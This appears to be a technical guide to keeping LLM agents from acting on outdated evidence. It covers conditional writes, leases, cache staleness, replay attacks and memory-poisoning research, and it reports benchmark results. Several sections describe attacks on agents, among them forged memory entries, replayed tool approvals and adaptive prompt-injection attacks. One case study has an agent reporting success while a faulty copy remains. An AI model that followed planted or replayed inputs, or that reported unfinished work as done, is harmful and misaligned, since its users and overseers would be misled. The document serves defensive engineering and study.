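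Ignoring a server without a lease is cautious, because the management program no longer has current information about that server's state. However, it also makes a failure to renew leases look like a shortage of servers.

### Making a write conditional on the version

An agent can protect a write by naming the version it read and asking the service to reject the write if that version has changed. Suppose the migration agent has to edit service 9's configuration, which contains a database address and a connection limit.

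| Time | Event | Revision stored |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent reads the configuration: old database, 20 connections | 17 |
| 10:00:25 | A colleague raises the limit to 50 connections | 18 |
| 10:00:40 | The agent sends "new database, 20 connections, only if the revision is still 17" | 18 (write rejected) |
| 10:00:55 | The agent rereads the configuration and sends "new database, 50 connections, only if the revision is still 18" | 19 |

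Without the condition, the agent's first write would have put the limit back to 20, and neither the agent nor the colleague would have received an error. The service compares the revision and writes in one step, so no other change can happen between the comparison and the write. If each Enactor's transaction had required the plan in place to be older than the new one, the transaction would have rejected the delayed plan.

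Many services already support conditional writes. For DynamoDB, AWS's *Optimistic locking with version number* recommends them where conflicts are rare and retries use few resources. AWS's *Best practices for handling concurrent updates in DynamoDB* warns that they don't work reliably when several regions hold copies of a table and the last write wins, because a write in one region may overwrite a write from another without a version check.

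The harness should keep the version number and add it to the write, rather than rely on the model to supply it. Zheng and colleagues replayed changes proposed by three small open models. When the model supplied the version, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the harness supplied it. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different version number from the one it had seen. Sometimes the record had since reached that number, so the database accepted an outdated change.

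A rejected write should make the agent reconsider. An agent that only fetches the new version number and resends the same change defeats the check. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different explanations after rejecting a write that was no longer safe in any form.

| What the agent learned | Tried the unsafe write again |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with data from a copy that might be out of date | 48.2% |
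| The version had changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A required condition had failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

Reconsidering takes a language model much longer than it takes an ordinary program. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several agents at once on ten workloads where the agents competed for the same data. When every conflict made an agent start again, the agents took longer than if they had worked one at a time, and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

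### Testing the real condition in the same operation

A version check also rejects writes after harmless changes. If a colleague corrects a comment in service 9's configuration, the revision number rises and the agent has to start again. The agent can instead send the change with the condition it depends on, such as "switch to the new database only if the service is healthy and nobody has frozen changes". The database that stores the configuration then tests the condition and makes the change in one operation.

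Zheng and colleagues compared the version check with the direct condition by pairing each harmful change with a harmless one. Neither method allowed an unsafe write in these trials, but the version check blocked 80% of the writes that coincided with harmless changes, while the direct condition blocked none. The agent's operation finished safely in 38.1% of all trials with the version check and 74.4% with the direct condition.

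The condition protects only against the hazards it checks for. Zheng and colleagues tested five more hazards that their conditions did not cover, and the conditions stopped none of them. The version check stopped three. It missed the other two because they involved changes in another table, which did not change the target record's version.

In one of these two cases, the agent deletes a file just as another job starts to depend on it, much like deleting the invoice tables while service 4 moves back. Zheng and colleagues added "and nothing refers to this file" to the delete command. This worked if the new reference was already in the database. If the other job was still adding its reference when the deletion began, the check didn't find it, and the deletion was unsafe in all 100 trials. To prevent this, both programs had to lock the file's record first, so that one waited for the other.

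### When every single check passes

Lyu and colleagues observed a failure that checks on individual records would have missed. A faulty release had put the wrong program version on several services in a live cluster, and agent A had to find and repair those services. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of them, geo.

A listed the services, then B read geo's faulty version and used it to make its copy. A then repaired the services on its list, which didn't include the copy. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty version and would serve real users at the next release. A's final check showed the copy, but A decided it was not part of the job.

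When B created the copy, its information about geo was still correct, so a version check on geo would have passed. None of the services on A's list had changed before A repaired them, so checks on those would have passed too. Only the list was out of date. To catch the error, A would have had to make its repair conditional on the whole list being unchanged, and then any new service would have interrupted its work.

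Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent, which notifies an agent when something it has read changes and lets the agent decide what to redo. It also stores a way to undo each write. On the ten workloads, correctness stayed within 5% of what agents achieved when run one at a time, and the work finished 1.4 times as fast. Without coordination, only 13% of trials succeeded. The approach relies on the model to judge whether a change matters, and DeepSeek V4 Flash got this wrong in 5% of trials.

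### Leases that expire

An agent can also keep others from making changes while it works by taking a lease, which is a lock that expires after a fixed time. The expiry matters because if an agent crashed while holding a permanent lock, nobody else could ever make a change.

A lease can also expire while its holder still treats it as valid. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, describes a program that takes out a lease, pauses for longer than the lease lasts, and then writes data as if the lease were still valid. Checking the lease just before writing does not fully solve this, because the write may arrive after the lease expires. Kleppmann mentions an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed data for about 90 seconds.

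The service that stores the data has to reject such late writes. Each lease comes with a fencing token, a number higher than the one issued with the previous lease. In an example from Hazelcast, a company that makes data-storage software, the first program receives token 1 and pauses until its lease runs out. A second program receives token 2 and sends it to the storage service. When the first program resumes and tries to write with token 1, the storage service rejects the request. It would also reject an old message that somebody replayed on purpose. The makers of etcd, a database that programs use to coordinate their work, point out that the storage service has to check the tokens itself.

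An agent that holds a lease while it thinks for several minutes needs a long one, and everyone else has to wait. When Lyu and colleagues made agents hold ordinary locks until they finished, the agents deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial, and the work finished only 1.04 times as fast as with one agent at a time. The agent should therefore plan first and take the lease only for the final check and the action. This works only if the final check covers everything the plan depends on.

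### Refusing to act when the local copy is behind

Kubernetes is software that runs programs on clusters of machines. Each of its controllers has a maintenance goal, such as keeping three copies of a service running. Controllers read the cluster's records from a local copy, called a cache, which usually lags by milliseconds but can fall minutes behind.

A controller can therefore miss even its own recent actions. Suppose it sees two copies of a service running and starts a third. If it checks again before the cache shows the third copy, it may start a fourth.

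Kubernetes 1.36, released in April 2026, prevents this in the DaemonSet, StatefulSet, ReplicaSet and Job controllers. Each controller records the version number of its last write. If its cache has not reached that version, it skips the action and tries again later. Kubernetes counts the skipped actions so operators can see how often this happens.

The rule does not catch changes by others that have not yet reached the cache. Suppose a controller's last write was version 108 and its cache has reached version 110. In version 112, a colleague reduces the number of copies from three to one. The cache is newer than the controller's own write, so the rule lets the controller replace a missing copy that nobody wants any more. Kubernetes' *KEP-5647* (2025), the design document for this feature, lists giving every controller a consistent view of the world as a non-goal.

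Skipping is also risky, because a controller that wrongly treats its cache as out of date could stop managing a resource altogether. Even a controller that is correctly waiting for its cache to update can look stuck.

In August 2026, version 1.37 extended the rule to a controller that adjusts the number of copies to match demand. Kubernetes (2026) also describes a stricter version for decisions that could disrupt running programs. The controller that monitors machines might treat a lease as expired because its cache is out of date, so it now reads the current lease directly before acting. This catches changes made by others up to the moment of the read.

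The migration agent's harness can apply both rules. After the agent writes revision 19 of service 9's configuration, the harness should discard any later read that returns revision 18. Before a deletion, it should query the live database, because a copy could be out of date.

### What TOCTOU-Bench measured

Language-model agents often check something with one tool call and act on it with another. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built TOCTOU-Bench to study this, with 66 tasks that involve banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. They judged by hand that 56 of the tasks could go wrong if something changed between two calls. In August 2025, they tested three defences with GPT-4o:

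- **Prompt rewriting.** A model rewords the request to discourage separate checks. "Check if file X exists. If it does, open it" becomes "Open file X, but only if it exists at the time of access". The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- **State integrity monitoring.** A program looks for risky pairs of tool calls. It found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, and 14% of those in the agent's plans.
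- **Tool fusing.** When the monitor finds a risky pair, the harness runs both calls as one tool, without going back to the model in between.

With all three defences, the share of completed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap in the fused pairs fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. On 66 tasks, the first drop is about three runs. The 12% also seems low, since 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. It may include only the cases the monitor detected, because a monitor that detects 14% of 55 plans would flag about eight, or 12% of all tasks.

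Rewriting the prompt can't help much if the agent has no tool that opens a file only under a condition. Fusing two calls into one tool removes the model's thinking time between them, but the service still receives two separate requests. The fused tool also has to test the condition and stop if it isn't met. In one example from Lilienthal and Hong, the agent had already chosen a Slack channel and written its message when the harness replaced the send command with "list the channels, then send". The new list makes no difference unless the tool compares it with the agent's choice.

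The benchmark counts opportunities for error, and nothing in its tasks changes between the calls. It therefore doesn't show how often the gap causes harm or how newer models would perform.

### What an agent can do without the tool's help

The strongest remedies depend on the service that carries out the action.

| Remedy | What the service has to do |
|---|---|
| Write only if the version is unchanged | Store a version number and compare it as part of the write |
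| Write only if a condition holds | Test the condition and write in one operation |
| Lease with a fencing token | Reject writes that carry an old token |
| Refuse to act when the copy is behind | Return a version number with every read and write |
| Run the check and the action in one script | Nothing |

A builder can add some of this without changing the tools themselves. *Atomix* (2026) puts an adapter around each tool to record what the agent has read and hold back effects until it is safe to release them. But every call has to go through an adapter, and a colleague who changes service 4 from her own computer would bypass it.

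If the service provides no way to keep a check valid and the builder can't control the other users, some gap will remain between the last check and the action. The agent can keep it short by putting both in one script that stops if the check fails.

The agent may also be able to prevent the change instead of checking for it. If it has permission, it could block new connections to the old database, then check that nobody is connected, and only then delete the invoice tables. A colleague who rolled billing back after the block would get an error at once, while the tables still existed.

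Otherwise, the agent should choose an action it can undo. It could rename the tables and delete them a week later, so a mistake would cause a short failure but no data loss. It can also limit the damage by removing one service's tables at a time. AWS plans a similar limit for its load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, after false alarms from health checks took working equipment out of service during the outage.

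The agent still has to check the result after it acts. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that agents became more reliable, without any change to the model, because they checked whether an uncertain action had taken effect before repeating it, as with the registry uploads. A check after the deletion can show that service 4 has lost its tables, but the agent then needs the backup to restore them.

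## Defending against old evidence supplied on purpose

Suppose an attacker wants to keep the migration agent from uploading packages. Three months ago, the head of operations signed a message that froze all uploads to the registry, then lifted the freeze a week later. On day three, the attacker sends the agent a copy of the old message. The agent checks the signature, finds it genuine and gives up on the uploads.

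Security researchers call this a replay attack. The replayed message passes any check of who wrote it, because the head of operations did write it and nobody has altered it, so the agent also needs to check when she wrote it. A replay can cause either of the agent's two errors. The old freeze makes an available action look impossible, while the day-one test report for service 4, sent again after the rollback, would make an unmet goal look met.

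### A key that was genuine but old

The best-known example is a flaw in a protocol that Needham and Schroeder published in 1978. The protocol gives two computers, A and B, a temporary secret key K for one conversation. A server S, which both trust, creates K. S also shares a permanent key K_A with A and another, K_B, with B. Below, {X}K means X encrypted with the key K.

1. A → S: A, B, N_A
2. S → A: {N_A, B, K, {K, A}K_B}K_A
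3. A → B: {K, A}K_B
4. B → A: {N_B}K
5. A → B: {N_B + 1}K

N_A and N_B are random numbers chosen for this conversation only. A knows that K is new because the server's reply contains N_A. B cannot tell whether K is new because the packet in step 3 does not show when S made it, although it must come from S.

In 1981, Denning and Sacco pointed out that an attacker who records step 3 and later obtains that conversation's key can send B the old packet and use the old key to answer step 4. B will then believe it is talking to A. In *Authentication Revisited*, Schroeder, Gifford and Needham summarize the criticism as saying that an enemy can keep up this pretence indefinitely.

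Step 4 shows that the other party has K now, but not that K is new. An agent that treats it as proof that K is new makes the same mistake as one that trusts a day-one test report because a colleague forwarded it this afternoon.

Denning and Sacco's remedy was for S to add the time to the packet, so that B can reject an old one. This leaves a smaller weakness, which Gavin Lowe described in 1997 and the French research laboratory LSV lists in its protocol library. If an attacker resends the packet immediately, B accepts it again as a request from A for a second conversation. Another remedy is for B to supply a random number first, which S then includes in B's packet.

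### Timestamps, counters and challenges

There are three standard ways to show that a message is recent.

| Defence | What the receiver checks | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The signed time is close to the present | Both clocks are right | A clock is wrong, or the attacker repeats the message at once |
| Counter | The number is higher than any before it | The receiver remembers the last number | The receiver loses its memory, or the attacker holds a message back |
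| One-time challenge | The reply contains a random number that the receiver has just sent | The sender can reply, and nobody can guess the number | The number is predictable, or the reply doesn't cover the facts that matter |

If the sender's clock is two hours fast, a message sent at 14:00 will carry the time 16:00, and an attacker can save it and resend it at 16:00. If the receiver's clock is slow, expired messages will look current. To stop immediate repeats, the receiver can also store a random number from each message it accepts. According to the textbook chapter *8.4 Authentication Protocols*, combining these numbers with timestamps keeps the stored list manageable, because the numbers have to be unique only within a certain span of time.

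A counter shows the order of messages but not their age. If an attacker intercepts message 41 and the sender writes nothing more, the agent will still accept message 41 when the attacker delivers it two days later. The fencing tokens described earlier are also counters, and they stop a replay only once the storage service has seen a higher token. Restoring the receiver from a backup can also bring back an old count. In *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, a receiver that restarts without saved records refuses every message signed before it began its new record. The sender of a refused message has to send a new one.

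Challenges need no shared clock or long memory, but the sender must be able to answer them. The challenges must also be unpredictable. If the agent numbered them in order, an attacker could send challenge 3 to the source in advance, save the answer, and deliver that old answer when the agent reached challenge 3.

An attacker can also try to get a valid answer from somebody else. *Computer Security and the Internet* (van Oorschot, 2021) describes reflection, where the attacker sends a challenge back to the party that issued it and reuses that party's answer. Naming the sender and the recipient in the answer prevents this. In a relay, the attacker passes the challenge to the real source and returns its reply. A thief can use a relay to open a car while its key is indoors. A relay matters less to an agent asking about service 4, since the agent still gets a genuine and recent answer.

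The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the internet standards body, describes how devices can prove their condition to others. Besides clocks and challenges, it covers epoch IDs, which are shared markers that change from time to time. A message with the current marker can't be older than the latest change.

### One challenge, step by step

Suppose the database server signs its reports with a private key, and the agent holds the matching public key. On day one, the server signed the statement m₁, "service 4 uses the new database", which gave the signature s₁. An attacker sends both to the agent on day three, and the agent computes

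Verify(public key, m₁, s₁) = valid

The calculation has only these three inputs. None of them has changed since day one, so the result will be "valid" on any day.

With a challenge, the exchange goes like this:

1. At 15:40:00, the agent picks a random 128-bit number r and asks, "Which database does service 4 use? r".
2. The server looks at its current connections and signs the whole reply: "service 4, old database, r".
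3. At 15:40:02, the agent receives the reply. It checks the signature, the name of the service and r.

Nobody knew r before 15:40:00, so the server must have signed the reply after that. The signature is at most two seconds old by the agent's own clock. An attacker can reuse a recorded reply only if it contains r. With a million recorded replies, the chance that one does is 10⁶/2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³³.

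The server has to sign the answer and r together. If it signed r alone, an attacker could attach the new signature to the old statement. The server also has to check its connections after it receives r. If it copied the answer from a day-one report, the new signature would cover a two-day-old observation, much like the old key in step 4 of Needham and Schroeder's protocol.

A builder rarely has to write this replay protection. When an agent opens a new encrypted web connection, both sides normally contribute fresh random numbers, so an attacker can't replay a reply from an earlier connection. The builder still has to make sure the answer doesn't come from a cache.

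### How Stuxnet replayed normal readings

Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, made a maintenance goal look met when it was not. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs how the software worked from its code and from evidence about the plant. The centrifuges tolerated very little gas pressure. A protection system isolated failing machines and released excess gas to keep the pressure down.

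An early version of Stuxnet, submitted to a virus-scanning website in 2007, took over the controllers of this system. It recorded the sensor readings for 21 seconds, then played them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. The plant's control program kept running, but it received the recorded readings and its commands had no effect. The operators' screens and automatic alarms relied on the same recording.

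More frequent checks would not have helped, because each would have shown normal pressure. A challenge to the controller would probably have failed too, since the malicious code ran there and could have produced the answer. The operators needed a reading that did not pass through the controller. Even some separate equipment may have been unsafe, because Langner thinks, though he is not certain, that the attackers also changed the calibration of the pressure sensors.

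According to Langner, the later 2009 version, which changed the speed of the centrifuges, did not use the recording, although many accounts say it did. It suspended the control program, which normally copied the current speeds into the controller's memory. Any screen that read this memory would have shown the last normal speed, about 63,000 revolutions a minute, while the rotors sped up to 84,600 or slowed to 120. The attackers had made the record stale on purpose. Langner suggests that staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their protective headsets. He also says that the extent of the damage at Natanz is unclear.

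### What an outsider can write into an agent's memory

An attacker can put something in an agent's memory without breaking into it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes how agents save untrusted material from their tools, such as web pages, during normal work. Some attacks use only ordinary requests to the agent. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes forged entries that look like the agent's own past decisions. The migration agent might save text from the team's channel, support tickets, code comments or the registry's error messages, so anyone who can write in those places can influence its memory.

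Once a planted entry is in memory, retrieval treats it like any other entry. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that retrieval ranks memories by similarity and never checks whether they can be trusted.

A date inside a text doesn't prove how old the text is, because whoever wrote the text chose the date. The harness can record when the text arrived, but the text may have been written long before then. The freeze notice, for example, was already three months old when it arrived on day three. To show that evidence is no older than a given moment, the agent has to issue a challenge or make the observation itself.

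*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes signing each memory entry, linking it to the request and tool call that produced it, and giving it an expiry date. This would expose many forgeries, but a genuine entry would still pass these checks until it expired, even if the facts had changed. *TRACE* gives the example of an authentic booking confirmation that remains traceable after somebody cancels the booking.

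### How well defences against planted entries work

Most defences check the content of a memory entry for problems. In *MemPoison* (2026), planted memories shifted 55% to 67% of answers from ten undefended agents towards the attacker's target. The rate was still 43% with a filter for unusual entries, and 27% when the stored text was cleaned. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains that such entries get through because they look like valid facts, policies or past experiences and contain no suspicious command.

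Results against a fixed attack can also overstate how well a defence works. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested warnings in the agent's prompt that had been tuned against attacks. On one set of tests, the injection rate for Kimi-K2.6 rose from 6.2% to 64.6% when the attack adapted to the defence. For DeepSeek-v4, it rose from 0.4% to 21.8%. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* reports better results for a defence that examines the structure of the agent's recorded reasoning. This defence cut the success rate of forged entries to as low as 0% and flagged none of 326 harmless records.

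The attacks may be harder to carry out in practice than in the laboratory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that one well-known attack reportedly planted over 95% of its entries, but largely in idealized settings.

An old, genuine entry contains very little that these filters can detect. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested such entries without an attacker. The agents' memory held an old policy that allowed a harmful action, such as releasing software with a single reviewer's approval, and a newer policy that forbade it. The memory had marked the old policy as revoked, but the agents saw only the policies' text. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok-4, made 1,620 decisions under each of these conditions.

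| Defence | Harmful action chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Prompt tells the agent to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Filter blocks actions that conflict with current policy | 18.1% |
| Memory withholds revoked entries | 0% |

The prompt helped little because nothing in the text showed which policy was out of date. The filter on actions did better, but the researchers had given it the text of the revoked policies, which a real filter wouldn't have. These figures come from Graphiti with its default search and Mem0 with its filter for expired entries turned off. With that filter on, as it is by default, Mem0 caused no harmful choices.

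Withholding revoked entries works only if someone has recorded the revocation, and it can fail even then. In a further test, Shen and colleagues stored the agents' harmful decisions as new entries. The next agent then chose the harmful action in 71.6% of cases, even though the memory still withheld the old policy. Graphiti's usual storage process kept few of these decisions, and the rate with that process was 7.5%. This is another reason to store the link from each decision to its evidence, as a truth maintenance system does.

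A second agent's review offers little protection if it relies on the same memory. When one agent had chosen the harmful action, a reviewer that searched the unfiltered memory with its own query chose the same action in 341 of 354 cases.

### Replayed tool results

In *TRAP*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replayed genuine, unaltered tool results to agents. In the main test, from October 2026, an agent working on one item received an approval that belonged to another. On average, 64.9% of trials ended with the wrong result, ranging from 1.9% with Claude Opus 5 to 96.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In a file-sharing test, the approval was for the right file but out of date, and the agents failed every trial in 22 of 24 combinations of model and software framework. These included every combination with Qwen3.8-Max, which had rejected approvals for the wrong file.

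The rates probably overstate the danger. In one email task the researchers print in full, the user tells the agent it may act on an approval already visible in the session if its own check is still running.

A model that resisted planted instructions could still be misled by old evidence. In two scenarios, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made no errors when the researchers added a malicious instruction to the old result, but it failed every time when they left the result unchanged. Labels reduced errors but did not eliminate them. When GPT-5.5 could see that a result was very old, its error rate fell from 100% to 60%. An explicit notice that the approval no longer held reduced it to 20%.

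Three checks outside the model removed the errors completely, in tests with GPT-5.5. They resemble the older defences.

| Check | Rule | Similar to |
|---|---|---|
| Call-ID binding | Accept a result only if it answers the request now pending | Challenge |
| One-shot ticket | Let each result authorize one action only | Remembered one-time number |
| World-state epoch | Reject an action if the item has changed since the result | Counter |

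None of the three blocked a legitimate action. A simpler check tested whether the result was about the right item. It failed when the agent received a result it had already used, and the agent shared the same file twice.

The migration agent's harness could adopt all three, but they have two limits. A call ID shows that a result answers the current request, but the tool may have taken that result from a cache. An epoch changes only when something notifies the harness of a change, so it would stay the same after a colleague's unannounced rollback.

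### Getting the evidence from its source

When a message says that a task is finished or forbidden, an agent should therefore check the source and base its decision on what it finds there. For service 4, it should query the old database. For the freeze, it should open the current policy page or start a new conversation with the head of operations. It should use an address already stored in the harness, because a link in the message could lead to a copy that the attacker controls.

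If the source itself might be compromised, the agent needs a second observation that doesn't depend on it. For example, it could create a test invoice and see which database receives it.

If the source doesn't answer, the agent should treat an unconfirmed completion as unfinished work. It should obey an unconfirmed ban for now, since uploading during a real freeze could do more harm than a delay. An attacker could exploit this caution by replaying the ban and blocking the policy page, so the agent should ask a person to decide after a set time.

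## Testing whether an agent notices that its evidence is out of date

Before giving the agent a real migration, its builder may want to know whether it would notice that service 4 had been rolled back. Most existing tests don't change work the agent has already finished, so the builder has to roll the service back deliberately during a test.

1. Let the agent observe a condition with its own tools, and log what it receives.
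2. Out of its sight, change the condition or leave it alone.
3. Let the agent continue with other work and finish.
4. Compare its final claim with the recorded state at the moment of the claim.

Without the log, the builder can't be sure the agent ever held the old belief. The change must also come early enough for the agent to find it. If it comes after the agent's last check, the test measures the time-of-check to time-of-use gap instead. A scripted run should confirm that the agent can still give a correct answer after the change.

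### Four kinds of episode

The test needs both of the beliefs that can make an agent stop, each in a changed and an unchanged world.

| The agent believes | World unchanged | World changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Service 4 migrated" (met) | It is still on the new database, so the agent should report success | A colleague has moved it back, so the agent should report that or fix it |
| "Registry refuses uploads" (impossible) | It still refuses, so the agent should report the block | It works again, so the agent should upload the package |

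If the world changed every time, an agent could get a perfect score by assuming that all its notes were wrong. The unchanged episodes reveal this strategy, and they also show how much effort the agent spends rechecking beliefs that are still true. If the agent fails many of them, the task may be too hard or the grader faulty. The changed and unchanged versions of an episode should otherwise be identical, as in Nakayashiki's matched worlds.

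Four measures describe the result:

- Missed changes: the share of changed episodes in which the agent never finds out about the change.
- Unnecessary rechecks: the share of unchanged episodes in which the agent rechecks the belief. These checks are unnecessary only in hindsight.
- Cost per episode: the time, tokens or tool calls spent on checks. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) charges each check one step from a fixed budget, which leaves fewer steps for the task.
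- Action after noticing: of the changes the agent found, the share that led it to the right action.

The final result alone is not enough to score the last measure. The log shows whether the agent received the new information, its notes or report show whether it understood, and the recorded state shows what it did. STALE's three kinds of query similarly separate recognizing new information from using it.

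### An example with 200 episodes

Suppose the builder runs 50 episodes of each kind, so the world changes in 100 of the 200. Checking service 4 still takes 20 minutes, and a trial upload still takes one minute. Assume that every check is accurate and that the agent acts on the result.

| Agent | Correct | Missed changes, "met" | Missed changes, "impossible" | Unnecessary rechecks | Checking time per episode |
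|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never rechecks | 50% | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 0 |
| Always rechecks | 100% | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 100 of 100 | 10.5 minutes |
| Rechecks only "impossible" | 75% | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 100 | 0.5 minutes |
| Rechecks half of each at random | 75% | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 100 | 5.25 minutes |

The agent that never rechecks gets half of the episodes right, although it misses every change. The agent that always rechecks catches every change but makes 100 unnecessary checks. The last two agents have the same overall score and the same number of unnecessary rechecks, but one of them would never discover a rollback. To see this difference, the builder has to report results for the two beliefs separately.

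An agent can also find every change but fail to act on some of them. If the second agent found all 100 changes but ignored 20, its overall score would fall to 90%, and it would act on 80% of the changes it found.

The number of changes tested also limits what the builder can conclude. An agent that misses none of 100 changes could still have a true miss rate of up to about 3%, with 95% confidence.

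### SpatialSTALE: spotting outdated claims

*When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, August 2026) uses a test called SpatialSTALE to separate noticing that evidence is out of date from acting on that knowledge. The agent has 50 steps to cross an 8-by-8 grid from one corner to the opposite one. Each cell is either safe ice or a deadly hole. The agent's memory holds 64 claims, one per cell, such as "SAFE at (2,5)", all true at first.

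Sun and Zhang then turn some ice into holes and some holes into ice, always leaving a route to the goal. They make 5 to 7 scattered changes, 12 to 16 clustered changes, or a series of small changes while the agent is moving. On average, 9% to 14% of the claims end up false.

The model sees the whole current grid, either as a text list of coordinates or as an image with the same coordinates marked on it. The memory is text in both cases. In the first task, the model has to say which claims are out of date. Its score is

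F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of flagged claims that really are outdated and R is the share of outdated claims that the model flags. A perfect score is 1.

When the grid was presented as text, four of the six models averaged above 0.88. The other two, both small InternVL3 models, scored about 0.22 and 0.31. The four stronger models' scores differed greatly when the grid was presented as an image.

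| Model | Fall in F1 from text to image |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.011 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.134 |
| GPT-4o | 0.598 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.830 |

Qwen still scored 0.887, so the images were readable, but GLM scored 0.067. GLM flagged claims that a cell was safe 4.5% of the time when the cell was a hole and 5.0% of the time when it was safe, so its answers hardly depended on the picture. It also reported full confidence every time, and in some answers it described a dark hole as light blue ice. A builder whose agent works from screenshots should test it with screenshots.

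Some models noticed one kind of change more often than the other. When Claude judged images of the clustered changes, it detected 94.5% of the cells that had become deadly but only 63.6% of those that had become safe. An outdated claim that a cell is deadly resembles false impossibility because it makes an open route look closed.

### SpatialSTALE: crossing the grid

In the second task, four models crossed the grid in 12,000 text episodes. They had no memory, the raw memory, or a filtered memory, from which the same model had first removed the claims it judged outdated. Results for a fourth version, with a single quick self-check, usually fell between those for raw and filtered memory. For the clustered changes, each pair of figures gives the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal and the share in which it died. In the remaining episodes, the agent ran out of steps.

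| Model | No memory | Raw memory | Filtered memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.8% / 28.0% | 14.4% / 74.4% | 32.8% / 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% / 30.0% | 40.4% / 49.6% | 49.6% / 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.0% / 8.0% | 80.0% / 12.0% | 82.0% / 10.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 83.2% / 1.6% | 74.8% / 21.6% | 83.2% / 10.0% |

GPT-4o died more than twice as often with raw memory as with no memory, even though the current grid showed it every hole. Across the three patterns of change, its fatal runs with raw memory lasted 8.5 steps on average, while its successful ones lasted 14.5. This suggests that the old claims led it straight into holes. But when the changes came during the crossing, GLM did slightly better with raw memory than with filtered memory.

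Skill at spotting outdated claims only partly translated into success at the task. Filtering outdated claims out of memory prevented many deaths, but GPT-4o and GLM had very different success rates with filtered memory, even though both were good at spotting outdated claims in text. GPT-4o did not do detectably better with a perfect list of outdated claims than with its own list. On a grid, its F1 score for spotting outdated claims had almost no correlation with its success rate.

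Sun and Zhang conclude that the remaining problem is choosing actions. They note that whenever GPT-4o died on a changed cell in the clustered set-up with filtered memory, its F1 score was above 0.9, and they infer that it had already removed the false claim. But a run can score above 0.9 and still miss a false claim, so the result with the perfect list is better evidence for their conclusion.

They also tried navigation from images, with only 10 grids. Filtering gave no consistent benefit to the models that had trouble judging images.

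The agent always saw the whole current grid, so its memory could add nothing useful and it never had to decide whether to look again. The migration agent does have to make that decision about service 4. SpatialSTALE therefore measures what happens after fresh evidence arrives, but not whether an agent looks for it.

### Benchmarks whose worlds change

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the procedure above. In one of its tasks, from October 2026, an agent books a clinic appointment. A web page shows where the appointment will take place, and the location changes when the agent makes its next booking request. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 cases with no further help, 2 of 16 when the confirmation page added a reminder and a link to the original record, and 15 of 16 when the page also showed the new location. It followed the link in only one case.

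In the other task, the agent approves an insurance claim, and the policy's payment limit changes after the agent has read it.

| Model | Limit not shown again | Current limit shown before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Without a reminder, Opus 5 reread the policy in all ten cases, and Sonnet 5 reread it in one. Each set of runs included only three or four controls in which nothing relevant changed, which is too few to measure how often the models recheck unnecessarily.

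In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), Huang, Guo and colleagues tested 20 models in November 2026 on ReScopeBench, a series of 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications. Between some tasks, a rule or the location of a resource changes without notice, and looking things up uses the same budget as doing the tasks. The researchers grade both how the agent does the task and what it saves in memory, since an agent can find a moved folder, finish the task and leave the old path in its notes.

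| Model | Average task score | Score on the first task after a change | Required updates saved after that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4% |

Gemini's 37.6% was the highest of all 20. Some of these updates changed facts the agent had never recorded, so Huang and colleagues also looked at 487 cases in which it had correctly saved all the facts that later changed. Agents had saved 21.5% of the replacements after the first affected task and 64.6% after the fourth. They kept about 90% of the facts that were still valid, so the main problem was failing to correct outdated facts rather than losing valid ones.

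The best-known benchmark of this kind is Meta's *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), which has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone, where messages arrive and time passes while the agent is thinking. Its Adaptability category tests whether the agent changes its plan after an event, for example when a friend suggests a different time for a viewing. The Time category tests whether it acts by a deadline.

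| Model | Adaptability | Time | Mean of five main categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 40.4% | 0.0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.0% | 4.4% | 56.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.9% | 1.2% | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 37.5% | 28.1% | 62.8% |

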